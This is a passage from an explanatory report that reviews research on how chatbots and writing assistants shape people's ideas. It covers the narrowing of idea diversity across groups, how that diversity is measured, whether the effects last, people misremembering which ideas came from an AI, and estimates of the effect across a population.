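A good deal of AI wording survived in those essays. The researchers counted people as heavy users if the AI had generated at least 40% of their text, based on participants' own estimates and the chat records. The extra neutrality may therefore come from sentences GPT-4o mini wrote, and it is weak evidence about text people write themselves. Lighter users' essays cited expert opinion, which the control group's rarely did. The AI may have influenced the kind of evidence they chose, although the lighter users had also decided for themselves how much to use it.

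The same researchers had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. The models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when told only to correct the grammar. The revised essays contain AI wording throughout, even though the writers' own views may not have changed.

Their comparison of peer reviews is more useful for tracing topics. It covered about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each with one review that Pangram classed as human and one as AI-generated. The human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to bring up reproducibility. A researcher could look for the same shift from clarity to reproducibility among reviewers who consult an AI and then write every word themselves.

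### Agenda-setting

Political scientists call influence over which topics people consider "agenda-setting". The theory, which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested in 1972, holds that the issues the news media cover most become the ones the public regards as most important. Bhat and colleagues suggest that a writing assistant can similarly influence which ideas a writer considers.

Research on newspapers had the same problem of cause and effect, because editors cover what people are already talking about. To solve it, King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets and had groups of them publish articles on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 additional Twitter posts in the broad policy area. This equals about 62.7% of a normal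 day's volume, or an increase of roughly 9% over the seven days.

Unlike a newspaper, an assistant chooses topics separately for each writer, based partly on the writer's own words, so it may often reinforce a topic the writer already had in mind. Writers can also mention a topic without finding it important. The essay writer might discuss lost trade because it was on her screen and still care most about her mother's walk from the bus stop. Asking writers to rank the issues afterwards and comparing their rankings with a control group's would test the theory more directly.

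AI can spread topics without writing any sentences for people to copy. In April 2023, the review site Yelp began showing the words "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance" to people writing restaurant reviews. A tick appeared beside each topic once the software detected that the reviewer had covered it. *AI in the Pen* (Wang, Liang and Wei, 2025) studied 1.56 million reviews from seven American cities, comparing the change after the prompts appeared with the change over the same weeks of 2022. The amount of text about service rose by about 5.5%, about ambiance by 3.3% and about food by 2%. Service's share of the average review grew by only about 0.6%, so the prompts mostly made reviews longer and changed their balance slightly.

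Yelp didn't assign the prompts at random, and ChatGPT was spreading during the same months. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they used Google reviews of the same restaurants as the comparison, which makes a general trend in restaurant reviewing a less likely explanation. But the number of Yelp reviews also fell by about 2.5%. If some people who used to post short reviews about the food stopped posting, the average review would include more about service even if the remaining reviewers wrote about the same things as before.

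## Measuring whether a group's ideas become more alike

After consulting a chatbot, three of the five invented residents gave air quality as their main reason for their view on closing the town centre. None of their letters looks wrong on its own, and someone who reads only Ewa's can't tell that two of her neighbours made the same point. A reader can detect the loss of variety only by comparing all the letters.

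To measure this loss of collective diversity, researchers have to compare people's ideas with one another, then compare the result with a control group's. Even a detector that always recognised AI ideas wouldn't measure it. If the chatbot had given each resident a different argument, every idea in the letters would be the AI's, but the council would still read about five different problems.

### Three measures of variety

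The most direct measure is the number of distinct ideas. Coders who don't know which participants used AI sort the ideas into piles, putting those that make the same point together, and count the piles. The residents' main reasons went from five piles to two. Coders can look past differences in wording, but they have to decide how finely to sort. They could count "Customers will stay away" and "shops will lay people off" as one reason or two.

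A simple count also gives a rare idea as much weight as a common one. If 91 of 100 people give the same reason and the other nine each give a different one, the count is ten, although most of the group agrees. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used an effective number instead:

effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each idea's share of the total. The effective number is 10 for ten equally common ideas and about 1.6 for the lopsided group.

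Sorting thousands of ideas by hand takes a long time, so many researchers use embeddings instead. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and the cosine similarity of two ideas is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A group's mean pairwise similarity is the average cosine similarity across all pairs of its ideas. The table shows two groups of three ideas.

| Directions of the three ideas | Similarity of each pair | Mean pairwise similarity | Mean similarity to the centre |
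|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60° and 120° | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0°, 20° and 40° | 0.94, 0.94, 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The last column shows another common measure. For each idea, researchers average the embeddings of all the other ideas and calculate how close the idea is to that average, the group's centre. They leave out the idea itself because including it would raise its score.

These scores depend on the task and on the software that produces the embeddings. If one group scores 0.42 in one experiment and another group scores 0.83 in a different experiment, we can't tell which group was more varied. A group's score is informative only when compared with the score of a control group in the same experiment.

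A test of that difference will make the result look far too certain if it treats the pairs as independent. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, but each person appears in 99 of them. One solution is to randomly reassign the participants to the groups thousands of times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

### Stories and toys

Much of the later research builds on *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea before writing, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

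Readers rated the novelty of stories 5.4% higher when writers could get one AI idea and 8.1% higher when they could get five. The stories also became more alike. On a scale where 100 is the maximum, similarity to the group's centre rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These numbers look tiny, but the control group's scores covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. (A range depends on the two most extreme stories, so a standard deviation would be a better yardstick.)

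About 12% of the writers offered AI ideas never asked for one, but Doshi and Hauser kept them in their groups, which preserved the random assignment. Doshi and Hauser also found that stories by people who had seen an AI idea were about 5% closer to that idea than the control group's stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. The stories therefore probably became more alike because the writers started from similar suggestions.

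In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments that Lee and Chung published in 2024, in which each participant submitted one idea for a gift, a toy or a new use for a household item. In one task, people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine participants independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". No two ideas from people without ChatGPT overlapped.

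That example is extreme. Nine people probably copied the name from ChatGPT, so a search for shared phrases would have found the AI's contribution. Across all five experiments, ideas were significantly less diverse with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons, but the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same five sets of participants.

One of the five experiments showed no clear drop in variety. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports the researchers' explanation that the task may have left little room for variety. It also reports that participants often typed similar prompts, so some of the convergence may come from the prompts as well as the model.

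### How large is the average effect?

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, which means that the work of people who used AI was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. Publication bias didn't explain the effect.

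If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.334 means that, about 59% of the time, a random text by someone who used AI will be closer to the rest of its group than a random text by someone who didn't is to the rest of its own. If AI made no difference, this would happen 50% of the time. An effect of this size would leave most people's ideas looking much the same as before.

An experiment needs about 143 people per group (16/d²) to reliably detect an effect of this size. With 50 per group, Rahman and colleagues had only about a 40% chance of detecting an average effect on written advice. Their control group read an AI-written passage, which may also have made that group's advice more alike.

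The average combines results from different tasks. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Writing about a town plan is probably more like the transport task. A few of the studies compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools spread, and these also showed a small fall in diversity, though other things may have changed over the same period.

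De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that an effect too subtle to matter in a single case can matter a great deal when many people use similar systems. When few people use AI, everyone else can still supply the ideas that AI users no longer mention. If nearly everyone uses the same few models, there may be nobody left to supply those ideas, even though the effect on each user is no larger.

The value of d also can't show which ideas disappear. The average can be the same whether everyone's ideas become slightly more alike or a few unusual ideas disappear completely. For the town council, losing every mention of disabled access would matter more than letters about traffic becoming slightly more alike.

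### Did the ideas converge, or only the wording?

In most of these experiments, AI could affect both what people said and how they said it. Dong and Yakura separated the two more carefully in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026). In March 2026, they asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to describe four experiences: a boring class, disgusting food or drink, a terrible film or programme, and a messy room. Each answer had a metaphor and an explanation, in the form "It feels like ... This is because ...".

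The researchers assigned people at random to three ways of working:

- One group wrote everything without AI.
- A second group received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing.
- A third group wrote their own metaphors and then received five possible explanations from GPT-4o.

People in both AI groups could use, change or ignore the suggestions. Dong and Yakura then measured how close each metaphor was to the centre of its group, both alone and together with its explanation. The table shows how much more alike native speakers' answers were with AI than without it, with margins of error in brackets.

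| What GPT-4o supplied | Metaphor alone | Metaphor and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors and explanations | +0.036 (0.017 to 0.056) | +0.028 (0.005 to 0.051) |
| Explanations only | +0.007 (−0.013 to 0.027) | +0.046 (0.022 to 0.069) |

The result depends on which text is embedded. With only the metaphors embedded, people's work became significantly more alike when AI supplied the ideas (p < 0.001), but not when it helped explain them (p = 0.516). Embedding the whole answer shows convergence in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

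Judging by the variation Dong and Yakura report, the increase of 0.036 is about 0.3 standard deviations, close to the average in the meta-analysis. The 0.007 figure is less conclusive on its own, because its margin of error includes increases of up to 0.027. But a direct comparison of the two AI groups, including the non-native speakers, supports a real difference between them. Metaphors were clearly more varied when people had written their own.

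This isn't very surprising, since the people who got only explanations had written each metaphor before GPT-4o commented on it. At most, earlier suggestions could have affected their later metaphors. The result is good evidence that writing an idea down first protects it, but weaker evidence about the common practice of asking a chatbot to improve a draft, because the writer may well change the idea after reading the reply.

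Dong and Yakura conclude that the AI explanations pushed people towards a common style, but explanations can also become more alike in content. For example, one person might compare a boring class to a broken lift and another to a queue at the bank, and both might accept the AI's suggestion that time seemed to stop. They would then be giving the same reason for different metaphors.

Researchers could check this by having one model reword every explanation in the same style before measuring again. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 product ideas, half from students and half from GPT-4. Before the rewording, GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students'. Afterward, 80% to 90% of that gap remained, so most of it came from the products themselves. For longer texts such as essays, researchers could compare outlines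 like those IdeaLens uses, then compare the full texts separately.

Without AI, the non-native speakers in Dong and Yakura's experiment wrote more varied metaphors than the native speakers did. When GPT-4o supplied metaphors, the gap was no longer detectable. The test of whether the gap had shrunk was inconclusive (p = 0.284), so the experiment doesn't establish that AI removed the non-native speakers' advantage.

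The researchers also had AI models imitate all the participants, using details such as their age, education and first language. Every imitation group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had received AI metaphors. This helps explain the convergence, because a model's suggestions cover a narrower range than people's own ideas, even when it imitates hundreds of different people.

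### When AI made ideas more varied

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite. Their 844 volunteers thought of creative uses for a tyre, a shoe, a table, a bottle or a pair of trousers. Before answering, each person ranked example ideas. In the control condition, all the examples came from people who had recently done the same task. In the other conditions, ChatGPT-3.5 had written a few or many of the examples, and the researchers sometimes labelled these as AI ideas.

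People who saw many AI examples gave answers that differed more from one another, whether or not the examples had labels. The researchers measured the median distance between all pairs of answers in each condition and got similar results with two other measures, including distance to the centre. The answers were no more creative, according to software trained on human ratings.

The researchers report the differences as Cliff's delta, which was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. A delta of 0.31 means that a value from the AI condition is higher than one from the control condition about 66% of the time. The values appear to come from repeated random samples of the answers, so the delta isn't comparable with the d of 0.334 in the meta-analysis. Seeing only a few AI examples had little effect, and the researchers found no difference from the control condition when those examples were labeled.

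Differences in the control condition explain much of the disagreement with other experiments. Each person's idea became an example for the next people in a chain of 20, and the ideas grew more alike along the chain. AI examples interrupted this convergence. Doshi and Hauser's control group, by contrast, wrote alone, with no earlier stories to imitate.

Both results can therefore be true. Suppose the last six speakers at a residents' meeting have all complained about parking. A list of arguments from a chatbot might give the seventh speaker something new to say. If the residents had instead written letters at home, the same list might have led them all to write about air quality. The experiment is good evidence that AI ideas don't always reduce variety, but it doesn't show what happens when someone who would otherwise have thought alone asks a chatbot.

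These participants also didn't talk with ChatGPT or ask it for anything, and they submitted a single short idea each time. Ideas within a chain influenced one another, so the 35 chains in each condition are a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the 3,414 total answers.

### Does less variety matter if the ideas are better?

AI often improves the average idea. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, by Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 raised creativity ratings by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations in Lee and Chung's experiments. Most of those gains are much larger than the average loss of diversity in the meta-analysis, but the two numbers measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

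A company looking for one good product may have little reason to care how varied its ideas are. Terwiesch and colleagues asked possible buyers to judge the 400 product ideas, all for items that would sell to students for under $50. GPT-4's ideas were more alike, with an average pairwise similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas from 2021. Yet 35 of the 40 most attractive ideas came from GPT-4. The quality of the best idea in a set depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much their quality varies. GPT-4's ideas covered fewer subjects, but their quality varied about as much as that of the students' ideas.

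GPT-4 produced its ideas without a human partner, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when people consult it. In experiments where people had AI help, those who would have done worst tended to benefit most. Doshi and Hauser found that AI ideas barely helped the writers who scored highest on a separate creativity test. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, AI metaphors raised ratings of novelty and surprise among native speakers by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 near the top. Among non-native speakers, only the lowest-rated metaphors improved. When success depends on a few exceptional ideas, the improvement in the average may overstate the benefit.

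Ratings of individual ideas also don't measure repetition. A judge who sees one Build-a-Breeze Castle may find it original, and another judge who sees the ninth may think the same. For example, a charity might receive 20 proposals and be able to fund five. With AI, the average proposal scores 7 instead of 6, but the 20 contain only four different projects. The charity is better off if it wants the single best proposal. If it wants to try five different approaches, it has only four to choose from, which the average score doesn't measure.

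The case for variety is stronger when people are trying to find out what could go wrong. A council that has read twenty excellent letters about air quality would learn more from a clumsy letter about disabled access than from another excellent one about air quality. Without the letter about access, it might approve a plan that leaves Ben's neighbours unable to reach the chemist.

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. A writer gets the whole benefit of a better story, while sameness harms readers and other writers. The comparison fits only where someone values the variety. If ten thousand people send similar thank-you notes to different recipients, it is hard to see who is harmed.

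### Errors that can mislead

If two groups differ in size, the larger group's ideas can look more alike even when they aren't. If any two ideas in a group have a similarity of 0.20, an idea's similarity to the group's centre will be about 0.37 in a group of 10 and 0.44 in a group of 100, because averaging more ideas cancels out more of their individual differences. That gap is nearly twice the effect Dong and Yakura measured, although their groups were of similar size. Counts of unique ideas also depend on group size. If any two ideas have a 1% chance of matching, about 91% of ideas will be unique in a group of 10 but only 37% in a group of 100. Researchers can avoid the problem by drawing samples of equal size from each group, or by using mean pairwise similarity, which doesn't change systematically with group size.

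Longer texts often score as more alike because they have room for more of the same material. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, native speakers without AI scored about 0.42 for similarity on their metaphors alone and 0.55 when the researchers added the explanations to the same metaphors. If AI leads people to write longer answers, some of the apparent convergence may come from length, so researchers should compare texts of similar length or include length in their analysis.

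Embedding similarity can also reflect style rather than meaning. Shared phrases may make different ideas look alike, while more varied vocabulary may hide that people are making the same point. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues proposed that AI makes wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike, and tested this on personal statements from 372,793 college applicants.

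A high similarity score may only mean that everyone answered the same question. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because many pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues scored pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median score was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was some convergence, but much less than a comparison with answers to unrelated prompts had suggested.

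A control group of people answering the same prompt without AI would show how much of the similarity comes from the prompt, but such a group has become difficult to find. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online and gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. When people in a control group secretly use AI, their answers resemble the AI group's, which hides homogenization. Dong and Yakura ended the sessions of people who repeatedly switched to another browser tab, including 24 in the group without AI, but this can't catch someone using a phone.

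Finally, results from a few prompts can be misleading, however many people answer them. Jiang and colleagues' best-known example used metaphors for time, which Schaeffer and colleagues found to be among the least varied of 12 topics they had chosen in advance. Dong and Yakura used only four topics, all of them unpleasant experiences. More writers would make their estimate for boring classes and messy rooms more precise, but wouldn't show whether people's arguments about a town centre converge in the same way.

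## Checking what remains after the AI session ends

Most of the experiments on group diversity measured people's ideas during or just after AI use. Suppose the essay writer does her next assignment, on merging two village schools, without a chatbot. Her ideas might still be more like those of other former chatbot users than if none of them had used one. She may also have forgotten which points in her first essay came from the chatbot, so she couldn't tell her teacher if asked.

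### Taking the AI away

Follow-ups of persuasive conversations showed that most shifts in political views fade within months. Researchers use a four-step removal design to test whether effects on people's ideas last.

1. Everyone does a task without AI, to check that the groups start out alike.
2. Researchers randomly assign some people to do similar tasks with an AI and the rest to keep working alone.
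3. They take the AI away and give everyone a new task.
4. They test everyone again weeks later.

A difference in the later tests may mean that the AI users picked up the AI's ideas or habits, or just that they had less practice at working alone. Dropout can also distort the result. If the people who relied most on the AI skip the last test, the effect will look smaller than it was.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran such an experiment with 61 university students in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024). Each day for a week, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, then proposed new features for a product such as virtual reality glasses. On days 2 to 6, 31 of the students used ChatGPT with GPT-4. Nobody had help on days 1 and 7, or on day 30, when a follow-up survey asked for uses for a sponge.

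The table shows how similar the uses were within each group.

| | Always worked alone | Used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap between the groups was 0.13 while one of them had ChatGPT, 0.03 on day 7, the day after that group lost access, and 0.06 on day 30. By this measure, about a quarter of the convergence remained on day 7 and nearly half on day 30.

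It's odd that the gap grew after the students stopped using ChatGPT. The change of object might explain it. The last test was also a survey rather than a laboratory session, so some students might have gone back to ChatGPT for it, and those who had got used to it may have kept using it in between. Another measure was the area that each group's ideas covered on a two-dimensional map of meaning. It was the same for both groups on day 7 (0.22) but smaller for the former ChatGPT users on day 30 (0.15 against 0.23). The paper gives no margins of error for the similarity scores and no dropout figures. It reports a very small p-value for day 30 but doesn't explain whether the statistical test allowed for each student appearing in many pairs.

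Liu and colleagues also concluded that the students' creativity fell back to its normal level without ChatGPT. The advantage shrank, but it may not have disappeared. On day 7, the former users still scored 17.6 for novelty, against 13.0 for the control group (p = 0.053). For day 30, the paper's text reports no difference in novelty, but one of its tables shows an advantage for the former users (p = 0.038). An experiment with about 30 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.73 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit.

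### Ready-made ideas and general strategies

The kind of help an AI gives may affect what remains after the session. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024) had 460 people think of creative uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. One group worked alone. Another saw seven uses that GPT-4o had suggested for each object. The last group saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that prompts people to substitute, combine or adapt things. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

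In this final round, people who had seen the strategies had less original ideas than the control group (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more alike (p = 0.017). Ideas were also more alike across the group, although the paper gives no p-value for this. People who had seen ready-made ideas didn't differ significantly from the control group in originality or in the variety of each person's ideas.

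This is less surprising than it sounds, because a strategy applies to any object, while a clever use for a shoe is little help with a bottle. The essay writer can't use an argument about air quality in an essay about merging schools, but if the chatbot had taught her to begin every policy question by asking who loses money, she could easily ask that again.

A one-minute break is too short to show that the effect lasts. No group got the same checklist from a teacher or a book, so the cause may be SCAMPER itself rather than the AI. Kumar and colleagues also mention tiredness as a possible explanation, since people given strategies had more to read and think about in the earlier rounds.

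Their other experiment tested problem solving by asking 640 people to find a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". GPT-4o gave one group the answers and another group hints. When participants later worked without help, the hint group solved 10.6 percentage points fewer puzzles than the control group (margin of error 2.7 to 18.6), while the answer group did about as well as the control group. The analysis seems to treat each person's two final puzzles as if they came from different people, so the true margin is probably wider. The result concerns skill more than influence on ideas, but it is a reason not to assume that a chatbot has less lasting effect when it gives hints than when it gives answers.

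De Rooij and Biskjaer's 2026 meta-analysis is the closest thing to a replication. They separately analysed the studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI, and found that the convergence carried over to those tasks. According to Dolan, they call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a small group of studies. That group may include the experiments by Liu or Kumar, in which case the meta-analysis adds less new evidence than it seems to.

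A convincing test would have to be much larger. In the meta-analysis, the average effect with AI help was d = 0.334. If a quarter of that remained, d would be about 0.08, and an experiment would need roughly 2,300 people per group to detect it reliably. A null result with 50 people per group would be only weak evidence that no effect remained.

### Learning an AI's bias

People may also learn to judge as an AI does. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The first 50 people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias and chose "sad" 65% of the time.

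Another 50 people then did the task with this AI. They judged each set of faces before seeing the AI's answer, so they couldn't copy it. They had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI. While working with it, they chose "sad" in 56.3% of their first answers (margin of error 54% to 59%), and the share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

Unlike most research on AI influence, this experiment also tested a human source. People who saw another person's answers instead of the AI's didn't become significantly more biased, but the human answers were less biased than the AI's, at 55% "sad", so there was less bias to learn. When the researchers told people that the AI's answers came from a person, the bias still grew, but more slowly. Both the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to have contributed to the growth in bias.

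Glickman and Sharot got a similar result with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When they asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the images showed White men. They then showed 100 people photos of six real people and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants made these choices before and after viewing either the generated images or, in the control group, abstract patterns. Among those who saw the generated images, the share of choices going to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while in the control group it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The uncertainty range for the difference between the groups' changes was about 1 to 13 percentage points. Some participants may have guessed what the test was about, since they had just seen dozens of pictures of financial managers.

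These experiments are good evidence that a person can absorb an AI's bias and apply it to new cases. They don't show that the bias lasts, because the researchers tested people during or straight after the interaction. The researchers say its duration needs more research. A classifier that repeats the same error 300 times also exposes people to a much more consistent bias than a chatbot that discusses a different subject every day. AI can also improve people's thinking. In a related task, an accurate AI made their own judgements more accurate.

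### The "Your Brain on ChatGPT" study

The study that drew the most public attention is weak evidence about lasting effects. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used scalp sensors to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Chayka reports in *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (The New Yorker, 2025) that the ChatGPT users showed less brain activity than either other group. In one round, 80% of them couldn't quote from their own essays.

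Neither result shows that any effect on thinking lasted after the session. A person who pastes in a paragraph composes less than one who writes it, and has less reason to remember it. The ChatGPT users' essays were also very similar, but the similarity could come from sentences ChatGPT wrote rather than from any change in the writers' thinking.

Kosmyna and colleagues included a removal test in a fourth session, where former ChatGPT users wrote without it and people who had worked unaided used it. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part, split between the two groups. With groups this small, one or two unusual people could change the result, and those who came back may have differed from those who didn't. Other researchers criticised the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results in a published comment.

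### Remembering whose idea it was

Psychologists distinguish remembering something from remembering where it came from, which they call source memory. People usually have to infer the source from details such as what the page looked like, where they were sitting and how hard they had to think. When those details fade, an idea that comes to mind easily can feel like one's own. Psychologists call this unconscious borrowing cryptomnesia, and observed it in brainstorming groups long before chatbots existed.

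A chatbot's suggestions may be especially easy to confuse with one's own ideas, because they answer the writer's question and appear while she is working. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people remember the source of ideas and sentences. Participants listed five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then added a sentence about each idea. For half the ideas and half the sentences, they had to paste in text from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1-mini. They wrote the rest alone.

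About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI, then answered the same question about the sentence itself. The researchers left out 16 of the 200 people who gave complete answers in the first part, because six didn't finish the second part in time and ten hadn't done the tasks properly. The table shows how often the remaining 184 were right.

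| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had taken an idea from the AI and put it into their own words, they were wrong about its source 62% of the time (margin of error 58% to 66%), which is worse than chance. The essay writer used her chatbot this way, and it leaves no AI text for a prose detector to find.

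In the second part, the participants saw only the sentences, not the few keywords that made up the original idea. Someone who recognised a sentence as her own may have assumed the idea was hers too. This makes the test harder but also more realistic, because a writer who rereads her essay sees her own sentences and not the chatbot's list of arguments.

Asking people how sure they are doesn't help. For AI ideas in their own sentences, participants' confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was less than one point higher when they were right than when they were wrong. They also overestimated, by 12% on average, how many ideas they had attributed correctly. Those who thought they had done well had done hardly any better than the rest.

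The error rates might be lower in ordinary writing. Forty small ideas in one long session are easy to mix up, but someone who takes two arguments from a chatbot for an important essay may remember them well. Fewer than 10% of the participants had guessed that the second part would test their memory, and people who expect such a test could take notes. The experiment shows that people forget which ideas came from an AI, but because no group worked with a human partner, it doesn't show that they forget this more often than they would with a colleague's ideas.

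### Why an honest statement can be wrong

Suppose a class's essays contain 100 points, 20 of them from chatbots, and the students wrote every sentence themselves. A week later, their teacher asks them to list the points that came from AI. Even if every student tried to answer truthfully, at the error rates in the table they would correctly list about 8 of the 20, miss the other 12, and wrongly include about 6 of their own. More than two in five entries on the list would be mistakes.

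Other false statements are deliberate or at least convenient. Zindulka and colleagues cite research in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still didn't name the AI as its author. A teacher who finds a borrowed point missing from the list can't tell whether the omission was an honest mistake, so the omission alone is poor evidence of dishonesty. A confident denial isn't good evidence of independent work either.

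Most people can probably say whether they used a chatbot for an essay last week, but they are less reliable about which ideas it gave them. Even with a perfect memory of the chat, they couldn't know how much it influenced them.

Glickman and Sharot tested that last kind of self-report. They had 120 people estimate how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from several algorithms, including one that was always accurate and one that was consistently about 25 points too high. Compared with how people had done alone, the biased algorithm shifted their estimates about as much as the accurate one improved them. Yet participants reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. People may be more willing to credit an influence they approve of, or they may not notice a bias they have come to share.

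### What to record instead

Three kinds of record can replace or check people's memories, and each has a different privacy cost.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs and saved drafts | Which ideas the writer saw, and when | Whether she would have had them anyway | High, as chats can contain private matters and half-formed opinions |
| Notes made while writing | Where she thought each idea came from at the time | Ideas she borrowed without noticing | Low, if the notes cover only the finished points |
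| A later test without AI | The average effect that remains in a group | The source of any one idea | Moderate, because researchers must link each person's answers over weeks |

Zindulka and colleagues recommend that writing software keep a record of AI contributions, and suggest that teachers and reviewers could ask for it along with the finished work. They cite HaLLMark, a system that stores a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions as she works. The record has to include the chat if it is to capture ideas that came from the AI.

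But the chat may contain her mother's medical history or an opinion she tried out and rejected. If she knows her teacher will read all of it, she may avoid the questions she most needs to ask, or ask them on her phone instead. She could keep the log on her own computer and share only the relevant parts when someone disputes a point. That protects her privacy better, but it lets her leave out whatever she doesn't want the teacher to see.

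Keeping notes takes less work. The writer could mark each point in her outline as "mine", "chatbot" or "not sure" before she starts on the sentences. A dated list of her points from before she opened the chatbot is even better, since nothing on it can have come from that conversation. Nobody has measured how accurate such notes are, because Zindulka and colleagues tested people only after a week. Researchers could easily add a group that answers the same questions immediately. Taking notes might also make people more careful about what they borrow, which is fine in a classroom but would change the behaviour a researcher wants to measure.

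Later tests suit researchers better than teachers because they require a control group and can't support conclusions about a single student. Researchers have to keep contact details to invite people back, but they can store these separately from the answers, link the two with a code, and delete the code after the last round. They should also ask how much each person used AI between the tests. A full log would be more accurate than people's recollections, but it would require collecting weeks of private conversations unrelated to the study.

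## Estimating the influence across a population

An experiment shows how much a chatbot influenced the people who took part. To estimate the influence on a whole society, researchers also need to know how many people consult chatbots, which ones they use, how often, and what they would have consulted otherwise. For opinions on a single question, the simplest estimate is:

average influence = share of people who consult a chatbot × average effect on those who do

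Suppose 20% of a town's residents ask a chatbot about closing the centre to cars, and this raises their support for the closure by 0.6 points compared with thinking about it on their own. The average effect across the town is 0.12 points. But if those residents would otherwise have searched the web, and searching would have raised their support by 0.4 points, the chatbot added only 0.2 points per user, or 0.04 across the town.

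Loss of variety doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users, because it depends on pairs of people. Suppose two residents' letters have an average cosine similarity of 0.50 if both writers used the same chatbot and 0.40 otherwise. If a share p of residents use it, a random pair are both users with probability p², so:

mean pairwise similarity = 0.40 + 0.10p²

When 10% of residents use the chatbot, the mean similarity is 0.401, an increase too small to notice. When 90% use it, the mean is 0.481. A ninefold increase in users therefore raises the added similarity 81-fold, from 0.001 to 0.081, although the chatbot's effect on each pair of users is unchanged. A study done when few people used AI could therefore find almost no homogenization and be a poor guide to later years.

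The added similarity also depends on the number of chatbots in use. If users split evenly between two chatbots with unrelated suggestions, it halves. Real chatbots' suggestions overlap, so a second one would probably reduce it by less than half.

### What people ask chatbots for

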